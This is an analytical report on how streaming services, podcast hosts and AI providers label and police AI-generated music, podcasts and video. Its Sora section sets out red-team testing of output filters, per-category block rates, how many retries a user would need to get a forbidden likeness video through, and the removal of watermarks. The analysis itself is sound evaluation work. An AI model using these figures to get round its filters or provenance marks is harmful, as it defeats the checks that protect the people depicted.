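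Musicians send Spotify tens of thousands of AI credits a day. Spotify counts each role separately, so a song generated entirely by AI could account for four credits (lyrics, vocals, instruments and production), and 40,000 credits might cover only 10,000 songs. Deezer detects nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, and delivery companies usually send the same songs to Spotify. Most AI-generated songs therefore probably arrive there without a credit.

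### Spotify's rules since September 2025

Spotify announced its main AI policies on September 25, 2025. It would allow a song to imitate a singer's voice only if the singer had authorised it, whether or not the uploader used AI. A new filter would detect signs of spam, such as mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, and tracks just long enough to earn royalties, and Spotify would stop recommending the tracks it flagged. Spotify promised to introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people. It also committed to the DDEX credits and said it would not demote songs because their makers disclosed using AI.

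The same announcement contained Spotify's most quoted figure, the removal of more than 75 million "spammy tracks" over the previous 12 months. The figure covers spam of every kind, so it is not a count of AI songs. It averages about 205,000 removals a day, while Deezer was then receiving about 107,000 tracks a day in total. Unless Spotify received far more music than Deezer, many of the removed tracks must have been older uploads.

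At the press briefing, Spotify's Sam Duboff was asked about the Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band that had attracted millions of streams that summer. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* quotes him as saying that with AI credits available, "the news cycle, the fan interest would have been really different". This is doubtful, because the band's creators had circulated AI-generated photographs of musicians who didn't exist (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*), and people who go to that trouble are unlikely to fill in an optional form truthfully.

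Spotify's next measure, introduced on April 30, 2026, was a "Verified by Spotify" badge that didn't depend on the form. It was for artists with a sustained audience, a clean record under Spotify's rules and signs of a real person behind the profile, such as concert dates or linked social accounts. Human reviewers help decide who qualifies. Profiles that appeared to mainly represent AI artists were not eligible. Spotify said the badge would cover more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for.

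Faking a year of concerts is much harder than leaving an AI-disclosure box unticked, so checking for concerts and a following makes it harder for synthetic artists to pass as human. But these criteria disadvantage newcomers. A teenager who has recorded one song in her bedroom has no concerts and no following, so she looks much like a synthetic singer with one song.

On August 11 Spotify asked artists to declare "AI Personas", which it defines as public identities that represent an AI-generated, photorealistic human. Its reviewers also look for undeclared personas among profiles above a certain audience size. Badges were due to appear from mid-September. By default, Spotify leaves the music of AI personas out of its recommendations. Spotify says artists can appeal against a badge it applies, but it makes the final decision.

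Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* emphasised that the badge concerns the identity an artist presents, not the music. A man who uploads a thousand Suno songs under his own name and photograph is not an AI persona. Neither is an artist depicted as a cartoon cat, because nobody would mistake the image for a photograph of a person. But a singer who records everything herself and uses an AI-generated portrait seems to fit the definition, and she could lose her recommendations.

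The persona rule also gives owners a reason not to declare. If Spotify finds an undeclared persona, it applies a badge reading "Likely AI Persona", which the owner can change to "AI Persona" by confirming it. Either badge removes the music from recommendations. An owner who doesn't declare keeps being recommended until reviewers notice, and is then treated the same as one who declared on the first day. Declaring a persona therefore means giving up listeners voluntarily, whereas AI credits have no effect on recommendations.

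### Apple's required tags

Apple Music introduced its "Transparency Tags" on March 4, 2026. 9to5Mac quoted the email in which Apple described the four parts of a release they cover:

- **Artwork:** AI generated a material portion of an album's still or moving artwork.
- **Track:** AI generated a material portion of the sound recording.
- **Composition:** AI generated a material portion of the lyrics or other elements of the composition.
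- **Music video:** AI generated a material portion of the video.

Record companies and distributors could start using the tags immediately and would have to use them later. Anthony (2026), in *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, objected that Apple treated a missing tag as meaning that no AI was used, although tags were not yet compulsory. The objection was right, because an untagged AI song could have passed as one made without AI. On Spotify, listeners can't infer anything from a blank credit.

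Apple made the tags compulsory in an email of August 20. According to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026), Apple requires a tag whenever AI created "a material portion of the content". This includes songs from AI platforms, which Apple defines as "anything that is primarily derived from a generative AI service". Apple planned to show listeners a "Made With AI" label later in the year.

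The "material portion" threshold is hard to apply. An eight-second AI-generated choir is a small part of a four-minute song, but it may be the part listeners remember most. Anthony noted that in the March version, Apple left the decision to the company supplying the song. A cautious record company and a careless one could therefore tag the same recording differently without either lying.

Apple also has a tool for checking declarations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés*. It had evidently been able to recognise AI music for some time, since it had already said that more than a third of uploads were "100% AI", a figure it could hardly have got from optional tags. Such songs account for less than 0.5% of listening, according to Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*.

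Even if Apple can detect AI music, it has reasons to rely on tags. It says the companies supplying the music are "best positioned to know how their content was created". That is true of songwriting, because a recording doesn't reveal whether AI wrote the song. Relying on suppliers also protects Apple. If Apple wrongly labelled a human recording as AI, it would be responsible for the mistake, but if a record company supplies the tag, the musician has to complain to the record company.

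### Two labels for the whole industry

On July 10, 2026, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and IFPI proposed a common labeling scheme for all streaming services. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines a recording as "AI-Generated" if AI made all or the primary portion of its creative elements, as with an AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, or a song made entirely from a prompt. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created it, performing the lead vocal and primary instruments, and AI supplied some other expressive elements. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI music is already here* reports that the suggested icons are a capital "AI" for generated recordings and a lower-case "ai" for assisted ones.

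The scheme is voluntary and for now covers only the recording, not the lyrics, composition, videos or cover art. The table compares how the three systems would probably treat five songs if everyone declared honestly.

| How the song was made | Spotify credit | Apple tag | RIAA–IFPI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote and performed it; AI helped with mixing | None | Probably none | Probably none |
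| People wrote and performed it; AI made the album cover | None | Artwork | None |
| AI wrote the words and tune; people performed them | Lyrics | Composition | None |
| A person wrote and sang it; AI played the band | Instruments | Track | AI-Generated |
| AI made everything from one typed sentence | All roles | Track and composition | AI-Generated |

The songwriter who sang over a backing band generated by Suno gets the same industry label as someone who only typed a one-sentence prompt. IFPI says its labels separate "wholly AI recordings" from those where artists used AI in limited ways, but her recording fits neither description. A singer who performs a song written entirely by a chatbot needs no label. That is defensible because the scheme covers recordings, but it would mislead a listener who wants to know whether a person wrote the words.

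Vocals can also be hard to label. A singer might perform a song in English and use software to produce a Spanish version in her own voice. She has consented, and the phrasing may be hers, but it is unclear whether she "performed" the Spanish vocal or AI generated it. Spotify's credits handle such cases better because they describe roles and allow separate credits when a person and AI share a role, though they are harder to read at a glance than an icon.

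The choice between the two labels already affects chart eligibility. DW reported that Australia's official charts, using the July definitions, stopped accepting AI-generated recordings from the chart dated August 31, while AI-assisted ones can still qualify. The songwriter with the Suno band could therefore lose her place in the charts by labelling her song correctly. Tidal might also remove the song if it treated the industry's "AI-Generated" label as meaning "wholly AI-generated", although its own policy permits recordings like hers.

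The major record companies have an interest in where the line falls, because a definition that puts a singer with an AI band in the same category as a spammer is convenient for companies that sell music with human bands. Less than three weeks after the scheme appeared, the majors called for charts around the world to exclude AI songs (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). The scheme's backers include independent record companies and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which makes it less likely that the majors simply wrote the definitions to suit themselves, but no AI company is among the backers.

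### The leaked record-company report

On December 7, 2026, the Guardian described a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name, on how Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal label AI music. The report covered acts such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, and found AI-generated songs with millions of plays and no AI label. Neither Houghton nor the summary of the story by Anadolu Ajansı, a Turkish news agency, gives the number of songs the company examined or its method of choosing them. The findings therefore can't show what share of AI music goes unlabelled or how much the services differ.

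The record company rated Deezer, which relies on detection, the most consistent. Deezer replied that some uploaders remove the traces of AI from their files and that a future update would probably catch the songs in question. YouTube added labels to the songs the Guardian raised. Tidal did not respond.

Apple's position is less clear. Anadolu reported that Apple did not say whether it would label the songs. According to Houghton, Apple was notifying the record companies and delivery companies involved so that they could review the tracks and add tags. These accounts can both be true, since Apple can ask others to add tags without promising to add them itself. The reply suggests that when Apple's checking tool flags a song, Apple asks the company that left off the tag to review it. This helps human musicians, because a mistaken flag can be corrected before a label appears, but a dishonest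 supplier can give the same answer again. Apple could hold new releases until it receives evidence, as a television clearance editor would hold a commercial.

Spotify told the Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music and again cited the 75 million tracks. Houghton's account places their removal in October, but the number matches the one from September 2025, so both almost certainly refer to the same removal. Spotify also said that it labels AI personas only when listeners might mistake them for people. Yet some of the acts were presenting themselves as human musicians and were still unlabelled when the article appeared. This is more damaging than a missing AI credit, which breaks no Spotify rule. Spotify's reviewers were supposed to examine acts with millions of plays first, and the badges had been due for almost three months. The reviewers might have looked at these acts and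 decided they needed no label, but Spotify did not say so.

The record company has an interest in publicising such gaps, so its examples may not be representative. But anyone can open two apps and see that a release can be labelled on one service and not on another. The mismatch doesn't prove which service is right, because the label could be a false positive, though this is unlikely for acts widely known to be AI-generated.

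### What a false declaration should cost

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on copyright and AI, told the Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and relied too much on voluntary disclosure. Universal had asked in September 2025 for penalties for repeat infringers. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often the services catch people.

Let *G* be what an uploader gains by hiding the use of AI, *p* the chance that the service finds out before the uploader collects that gain, and *F* the penalty. An uploader who cares only about money will lie when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pF*. To prevent this, *F* must exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If hiding AI is worth $40 over a song's life, the penalty must exceed $40 when the service catches half of the liars, $360 when it catches one in ten, and about $2.11 when it catches 95%. When the only consequence is a corrected label, *F* is zero, so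 lying is profitable unless detection is certain.

A service that collects declarations therefore still needs detection tools, but it can use them to check those declarations and doesn't have to judge every song by a detection score alone.

Collecting the penalty is harder than calculating it, because an uploader with a throwaway account will abandon it. Services therefore need access to the money beforehand. They could hold back a new uploader's first few months of royalties, or charge the delivery company, which has the customer's payment details and can pass on the cost. Since 2024 Spotify has charged record companies and delivery companies for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming, so it already has a way to collect such charges. But delivery companies might protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, as DistroKid apparently did after Universal sued it.

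Penalising only repeated false declarations would reduce this danger. Suppose a service acts after three flags, and its detector catches half of undeclared AI songs and wrongly flags 0.02% of human ones. Someone uploading AI songs in bulk would reach three flags after six songs on average. An honest musician with 100 songs would have about a 2% chance of one wrong flag, but only about one chance in 800,000 of three. This assumes the detector's mistakes are independent, which they may not be. An unusual synthesiser that triggers one wrong flag may trigger one on every song, so a person should still review the recordings before the account closes. The penalty should be limited to clear cases, such as a wholly generated song declared as human. People should not be fined for misjudging a "material portion", because Apple's rule is vague.

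Reducing the penalties for honest declarations would help as much as punishing false ones. Spotify has promised not to demote songs for their AI credits, but it can't make that promise for other companies, and delivery companies forward one set of answers to many services. A musician who truthfully credits AI on Spotify may, by the same answer, lose a place on Tidal or in the Australian charts. Musicians' incentive to be honest with any of the services therefore depends on the strictest recipient's rules.

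## AI-generated podcasts and the companies that host and list them

Musicians usually have to go through a delivery company to get on Spotify, and either company can refuse a song. Podcasters don't need a delivery company, and they don't strictly need Spotify. Podcasting runs on public files that any app can read, so no company can refuse a show on behalf of the others.

### From the host to the app

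Hosts such as Spreaker, Acast and RSS.com publish each show's feed as a text file at a public web address. The file lists the title, description and location of every episode. Podcast apps check it periodically and display anything new. When someone presses play, the app typically fetches the audio directly from the host.

Apps find shows through directories, which are lists of feed addresses. Apple reviews a show when it joins Apple's directory, but later episodes appear without further approval. Spotify has its own directory, and the Podcast Index is an open one that any app can use. One click now submits a show to 16 directories, according to *One click to get into 16 podcast directories* (2026), from the trade newsletter Podnews.

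A television network receives a finished commercial before viewers see it, but a podcast episode is public as soon as the host updates the feed. Even if every host and directory then refused the show, its maker could put the files on a rented server, and anyone with the feed's address could listen by pasting it into a podcast app.

Listeners can add an unlisted podcast by pasting in its web address, but hardly anyone will, and this gives Apple and Spotify power over podcasts. A show missing from both would lose most of the people who might have come across it.

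### Inception Point AI

Inception Point AI became the best-known producer of AI podcasts by filling podcast directories with its shows. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, had been chief operating officer of the podcast company Wondery. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025) reported that Inception Point had eight employees and spent about $1 an episode. In September 2025, Indicator's *Inception Point AI wants to commodify audio AI slop* (2025) found 4,749 of the company's shows, including "How to Earlobe Kiss", on Spreaker.

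The company chose titles to match what people search for. In a Podcast Business Journal interview titled *Jeanine Wright*, Wright said a show about whales should be called "Whales". She also said that after Charlie Kirk was shot, the company had a show about him up within an hour and soon had three of the top five results for his name on Apple and Spotify.

Inception Point made its money from programmatic advertising, in which automated systems sell slots in whatever a listener plays. Twenty downloads of each of a thousand shows earn the seller about as much as 20,000 downloads of one. The company said an episode became profitable at about 20 listeners, which implies income of about five cents per listener.

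TheWrap reported that the catalogue had at least 175,000 episodes and 12 million downloads, an average of at most 69 downloads per episode. At five cents each, those downloads would have earned about $600,000 in roughly two years, against at least $175,000 in production costs. The remaining $425,000 comes to about $27,000 a year for each of the eight employees. This estimate is rough because some downloads carry no advertising and the $1 production cost per episode may already include some wages. But it suggests the company could struggle to make a profit even if a single episode could easily make one.

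Eight people could not have checked all the output. Indicator's reporter listened to 19 episodes that ran for 202 minutes in total, an average of between ten and eleven minutes each. At that length, a week's 3,000 episodes would last about 530 hours, and eight people listening for 40 hours a week would get through 320. Wright told Podcast Business Journal that there was "no way" her team listened to most of the episodes, but said that staff did listen to news, politics and health advice before release.

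Indicator reported that the 19 episodes included startling groans, randomly repeated words and nonsensical sentences. When the audio worked, the reporter heard basic facts padded with metaphors. The reporter chose which episodes to play, so we can't tell from them how common the faults were. But anyone who had played those episodes before release would have heard the faults.

The claim about health advice is harder to believe after April 2026. Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* found that the company had released 20 wellness shows in less than 75 minutes, on subjects including vaccinations, panic attacks and gambling addiction. One of the two AI hosts was called "Dr. Mara Lennox". Staff might have listened to all 20 beforehand and uploaded them together, but that wouldn't explain the errors that got through in a Spanish series about the writer Julio Cortázar, which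 wasn't health advice. One episode contained a passage in English in which an AI tool kept asking for clarification, and the previous episode ended with an AI's refusal, also in English. The Spanish audio never disclosed that AI had made it.

By that spring, Wright was claiming more than 10,000 active shows. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 there were 300, and the company had stopped trying to make money from them. The company, now called Liquid Studios, adapts existing material. Wright said some of the earlier publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but denied that the catalogue itself was a stunt. Podnews did not report that any host or app had forced the change.

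### Counting AI shows

The most quoted figure on AI podcasts comes from the Podcast Index. It found signs of AI generation in 4,243 (39%) of the 10,871 feeds created over nine days in spring 2026, according to Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. On one day in mid-April, the Index had put the share at 45.7% and classed only 44.6% as "likely legitimate".

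The Index sorts new feeds with an AI tool. One of its categories is "low-effort AI", so the tool seems to sort by quality as well as origin. Neither Landymore nor Podnews gives an error rate. If the tool catches a share *s* of AI feeds and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI feeds is (0.39 − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). A tool that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% would imply a true share of 40%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. A tool that catches 95% but wrongly flags 20% would imply only 25%. The false-flag rate could be that high if the tool classified any short daily show with a generic title as AI.

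One company also strongly influenced the figure. Wright told Bloomberg that Inception Point had launched more than 2,500 of its shows in three weeks. At that pace it would have launched about 1,070 in nine days, equal to a quarter of the feeds the Index flagged. The company has since cut back to 300 shows, so the share may well have fallen.

The number of feeds is a poor measure of volume. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* found only 433 shows from The Daily News Now!, another AI network, but the network published about 25 times as many episodes a week as Inception Point did. Seventeen minutes after Duke University's student newspaper published an article about a pole vaulter, the network had an episode on Spotify that repeated nearly all of its facts, often in the same order. The network's creator, Corey Cambridge, said that such examples were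 errors and a tiny fraction of the output, though even a tiny fraction of 11,000 episodes a day is a lot of articles.

The Index's figures don't measure how many people listen to AI podcasts. About 190,000 podcasts released at least one episode in one week of March 2026, and most new shows, whether made by humans or AI, have very few listeners.

### "Guaranteed Human"

On November 24, 2025, iHeartMedia, one of the largest American radio companies, began calling its stations "Guaranteed Human" every hour on air. In a memo to staff, Tom Poleman, the company's head of national programming, ruled out AI-generated presenters and music with synthetic singers posing as human, and added that "the podcasts we publish are also Guaranteed Human" (Venta, 2025, *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign*). iHeart's research had found that 90% of consumers want their media from real people.

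iHeart also owns Spreaker, which was hosting Inception Point's thousands of shows at the time. Those shows earned their money through Spreaker's programmatic advertising, as Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* had reported two months earlier. Hosts that sell advertising this way divide the income with the podcaster.

iHeart could defend itself by pointing to the memo's word "publish", since it commissions and promotes some podcasts under its own name, whereas anyone can upload to its subsidiary Spreaker. The distinction is fair, but a listener who hears "Guaranteed Human" is unlikely to guess that the promise doesn't cover a subsidiary. Inception Point's website named iHeartRadio as its advertising partner, yet iHeart's representatives told TheWrap they were unfamiliar with the company. That is possible if Inception Point signed up to Spreaker like any other customer,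 but it would mean that iHeart had not noticed a customer with thousands of shows.

Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind ‘Guaranteed Human’* summarises the fullest explanation of the pledge, which came from iHeart's chief creative officer, Rahul Sabnis. Sabnis said that music on iHeart's stations will always have a human behind it and that the company will never replace its hosts with synthetic voices. He presented the pledge as a statement of values more than a technical rule. The summary does not mention Spreaker.

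iHeart has used AI to translate some of its own podcasts into other languages, which raises a smaller difficulty. According to Digiday, native speakers and the hosts reviewed the AI-generated audio. This use seems reasonable, and the hosts agreed to it. But Acast's *Use of AI in podcasting* lists AI translation among the uses that podcasters must disclose, so a translated show could count as human at iHeart but need an AI notice at Acast.

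### An episode that lost its label

On April 28, 2026, Inception Point released a three-minute episode about petrol prices in a series called *101 – The Secretary of Energy*. On Spreaker, a clearly visible label identified it as AI-generated. Barrett Media found no such label on Spotify, Apple Podcasts or iHeartRadio, where the only disclosure was a disclaimer at the bottom of the description.

The description carried over to other apps because it is part of the feed, which every app reads. The label was apparently a feature of Spreaker's own pages, and even iHeartRadio, which has the same owner as Spreaker, did not show it. TheWrap reported that Inception Point's hosts announce at the start of each episode that they are AI, so a listener would probably have found out, but someone choosing between search results would not.

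*AI Disclosure In The Podcast Industry*, by the podcast advertising agency ADOPTER Media, proposes a standard AI tag in the feed that would work like the existing tag for explicit language. A podcaster or hosting company sets the explicit tag once, and apps can show a warning wherever the episode appears. An equivalent AI tag would have let any app display the energy episode's label.

Wright objected that nobody can say where AI content begins. She asked whether a tag should apply when a person reads a script from ChatGPT, when a synthetic voice reads a human script, or when a real interviewer questions a digital guest. These difficulties are real, and music services have faced similar ones, but most would disappear if the tag had separate fields for the script and the voice, as Spotify's AI credits have for lyrics and vocals. None of them applies to a show with an invented host and a generated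 script that nobody listened to before release.

Podcasters' worries about the consequences of disclosing AI use deserve more weight. John McDermott of Caloroga Shark Media, which uses AI in its productions, told Podnews for *AI in podcasts* that he would disclose anything but did not want to be "unnecessarily penalized for it". Some AI-voiced work has an audience; *The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama, has passed a million downloads. If apps or advertisers excluded every show with an AI tag, the makers of such shows would have a strong reason to leave the tag off.

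RSS.com already has a tag of this kind and has tried to give podcasters a financial reason to use it. Its help page, *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting* (2026), tells podcasters that tagging AI episodes keeps them eligible for advertising campaigns, and that RSS.com shows the tag to directories, listeners and advertisers. Tidal, by contrast, deletes songs that are honestly labelled as AI-generated. RSS.com's incentive would weaken if advertisers began to avoid tagged episodes.

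A host can also set the tag without asking the producer. Spreaker could suspect AI without a declaration when eight people were uploading 3,000 episodes a week. *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (Podnews, November 2026) found more than 20 shows made by Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and hosted on Meta's own servers. Meta knows which of those episodes its system generated, so it could write the tag into every feed. This would not cover producers who generate episodes elsewhere and run their own servers.

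### Apple's rule and Spotify's rule

Apple requires podcasters to disclose AI-generated audio and video. In December 2025, guideline 1.11 of Apple's *Content Requirements* required prominent disclosure in the audio and the metadata (the accompanying text) when AI generated "a material portion of the podcast's audio". By June 2026 Apple had removed the "material portion" threshold and extended the rule to video. The guideline now lists synthetic voices, AI-generated hosts and replicas of real people, and it requires disclosure for each episode and show, instead of each episode "and/or" show. Read literally, it requires a human interviewer to disclose an AI-voiced introduction.

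In May 2026 Spotify said it would remove podcasts that impersonate another creator without permission, "whether that's using AI voice cloning or any other method". It acts on claims it receives. Its policy, *Podcast content that impersonates another creator’s likeness*, also covers shows that present themselves as an "AI version" of a real person, so labelling a clone as AI does not exempt it. Spotify introduced verification badges for podcasts at the same time.

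Spotify's and Apple's rules apply to different shows. Inception Point's invented nature presenter, Nigel Thistledown, does not imitate anyone, so Spotify's rule does not apply to him, but Apple's requires a disclosure. A clearly labelled clone of a famous podcaster would satisfy Apple's guideline 1.11, although a separate Apple guideline against misleading uses of AI might still prohibit it. Spotify would remove the clone if the podcaster complained. Neither rule limits how many episodes a company may publish.

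There is little evidence that Apple enforces the rule. The energy episode was on Apple Podcasts with its disclaimer at the bottom of the description, which is hardly prominent. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report*, which EU law requires, lists two podcasts removed from its paid subscription service, one for inaccurate metadata and one for incomplete data. Neither removal involved guideline 1.11. But AI shows usually make their money from advertising and would not appear in a count of paid subscriptions, so the report is weak evidence of how Apple treats them. TheWrap reported in 2025 that Apple did not require disclosure, while ADOPTER Media, writing about the same controversy, pointed to the requirement on Apple's website. Since reporters covering the subject could overlook the rule, it was probably not causing many removals.

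Spotify can screen podcasts in bulk when it has a reason to. After reports of podcasts that advertised drugs, it told Senator Maggie Hassan that it looked for drug terms, monitored account behaviour and used AI to review new material, according to the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Apps have less reason to screen out dull AI-generated shows, which, unlike drug spam, are neither illegal nor embarrassing. An app gains nothing from refusing such a show, and it would have to answer for every human podcaster it refused by mistake.

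Smaller directories have gone further. One removes AI-generated podcasts altogether, a policy Wright called "antiquated" when her interviewer mentioned it. The Podcast Index seems to remove Inception Point's shows sporadically, but Podnews still counted more than 8,000 there in April. The Index also publishes a list of new feeds it has marked as spam, phishing or low-effort AI, which any host or app can use without building its own detector.

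### Cutting off the advertising

Since no company can keep a show out of every app, some hosts limit its advertising income instead. RSS.com lets a new show carry its programmatic advertising only if the maker pays for a subscription and the show has had at least ten listeners in the past month, Landymore reported. That minimum is low, and many of Inception Point's shows would have met it. Quartz adds that AI-heavy shows must also pass a human review, which is probably the more effective requirement. If RSS.com decides that a show is "slop", it removes the advertising and may remove the show.

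RSS.com faced a test of this policy in April 2026. Light Knot Studios had copied the names and cover designs of 75 successful history podcasts, including *History of the Germans*, and attached them to short daily episodes made with AI. RSS.com hosted the copies and kept 30% of their advertising income. Podnews's *The company cloning famous podcasts* pointed out that copyright law offered little help because the audio was new. RSS.com turned off the advertising, said it was assessing the shows individually, and removed them as Podnews was about to publish. Podnews's editor is an adviser to RSS.com, which may have made the host easier to reach than most.

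The owner, Ibnul Jaif Farabi, was back by November with a network of AI sports podcasts. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) reported that he was making more than 2,000 episodes a day, averaging about three minutes, and that none of them disclosed the use of AI. No host that pays advertising income had accepted him since April, so he was hosting the files himself and asking for donations. The shows still had 158,208 downloads in 30 days. Few listeners can have entered a feed address by hand, so some directories must still have been listing the shows.

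Losing the advertising probably cost Farabi about $7,900 a month, if those downloads would have earned the five cents a listener that Inception Point's figures imply. He puts his own cost at five cents, apparently for each episode, which would come to about $3,000 a month. Advertising would have comfortably covered that, but he now has to rely on donations. If the five cents covers a whole day's output, he can afford to continue indefinitely. Even at five cents an episode, an episode with advertising would need only one listener to break even, compared with 20 for Inception Point, so a host that relaxed its rules would attract such producers quickly.

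Advertisers could apply the same pressure to every hosting company. ADOPTER Media wants the automated exchanges to let buyers exclude podcasts above a certain level of AI content. The agency specialises in advertisements that presenters read aloud, so it gains if its clients come to distrust automated advertising, but the request is modest. Wright told Podcast Business Journal that no advertiser had objected to her shows. That is weak evidence of approval, because a company that buys programmatic slots chooses an audience and a price, and may never learn which shows carried its commercial. It can't opt out of AI shows unless the exchange can identify them. The exchange would have to get that information from the hosting companies, which take a share of each sale.

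## Sora, Grok and YouTube: enforcement by companies that make the models

Podcast hosts and streaming services spend much of their effort trying to detect AI-made files, whereas model providers already know what their own systems made and can refuse a request before any file exists. OpenAI, xAI and Google have used these advantages very differently.

### What a provider can refuse

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app where users could post their videos and watch other people's. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), filters checked the typed request and any uploaded picture, and could block a request, such as one for a video of a neighbour undressing, before the model produced anything. If the model did produce a video, more software checked its frames and a transcript of its sound, and could still block it.

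OpenAI tested this second check with thousands of prompts from testers trying to get forbidden videos out of the system. It ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then measured how many forbidden videos the check blocked and how many harmless ones it let through.

| Kind of content | Forbidden videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content using someone's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
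| Other adult sexual content | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

A check that blocks 98.4% of sexual videos using someone's likeness still lets through about one in 60. If attempts were independent, a user who kept trying would have a 50% chance of success after about 43 attempts. The real chance was probably lower, because the first filter would have stopped some attempts. Unlike a distributor, which sees only the attempt that worked, OpenAI could also see all 43 attempts on one account and close it.

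The check wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless videos in the same category. Ircam Amplify, whose detector Tidal reportedly uses, puts its own false-positive rate below 0.02%. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's harmless examples probably came from prompts written to be difficult. But a provider can tolerate more mistakes than a distributor, because someone whose request Sora refuses can reword it, while a musician whose song Tidal removes loses the song. Sora's mistakes still bothered users. Eight days after the launch, people were struggling to generate anything without an error message, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*.

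Providers are much worse at judging how people will use a video. For 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof, showed reporters a realistic clip of a woman telling a local news crew that she is going home without voting because her polling place has shut down. The clip would be harmless in a comedy but could keep people from voting if it appeared on a town's Facebook page on election morning. The prompt and the video would be identical in both cases, and a consent rule would not help if the woman is invented.

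OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable", and relied on user reports, human review and provenance marks in such cases. Reports and review worked inside the Sora app, where OpenAI could read the captions and comments, but only the marks stayed with a video after a user downloaded it.

### Consent for a face or a voice

Sora was meant to block realistic videos of living people, including public figures, unless they had opted in. To opt in, a user recorded their face and voice for a feature that OpenAI first named "cameos", then chose who could use their likeness. The user could see every video that included them, even another person's draft, and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI could enforce consent because it collected permission before making the video, whereas distributors cannot tell from a file whether the person shown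 agreed.

The block had gaps at first. Users generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20 OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and leading talent agencies, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened the controls.

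OpenAI reversed the burden for dead public figures, letting users depict them until somebody objected. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. About three weeks after the launch, his estate complained and OpenAI blocked videos of him, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. OpenAI also let other estates opt out, but defended the general rule by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. That is a good argument for allowing a sketch about Napoleon, but a weaker one for allowing videos of King, who has living children.

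One of the best-known estates in America and a famous actor with union support won both changes quickly, but other people had only a report button.

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. It loosened this rule in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated March 23, which let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and watermarked them whenever users shared them. But the attestation is a declaration by the user, the same kind of evidence that Spotify collects about AI vocals, and the person in the photograph might never learn of it.

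### Sora's marks and the end of the app

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that every video would carry a visible watermark and an attached record in the C2PA format. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora.

There were exceptions from the start. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version for software developers added neither mark, and that customers on the "pro" plan could download some videos without the watermark. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a user's test of their own downloads. Only the videos without the visible watermark had the attached record. If this one person's test was right, many downloads carried only one of the two marks OpenAI had promised. By March 2026 OpenAI was promising the visible watermark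 on only "many" videos.

Some people removed the marks at once. Within about a week of the launch, one unmarked clip had almost five million likes on TikTok, 404 Media reported. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable. He and Tobac thought the marks were still worth adding, since they stop people who won't bother to remove them.

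Even an intact watermark does not always alert viewers that a video is AI-generated. In October 2025, clips that appeared to show police pepper-spraying antifa protesters spread with Sora's watermark still on them. Millions of people shared them believing they were real, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, cited in The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*.

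On March 24, 2026, the day after it published the new rule on photographs, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app was using a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the developers' version to end on September 24. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that the company also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. Under that deal, Disney would have shown selected Sora videos on its streaming service.

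Enforcement may have made Sora easier for OpenAI to give up. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says limits on celebrity likenesses reduced interest in it. If so, OpenAI lost part of its audience by imposing those limits, contrary to the third condition for a good enforcer. Computing costs are still the better explanation for the closure.

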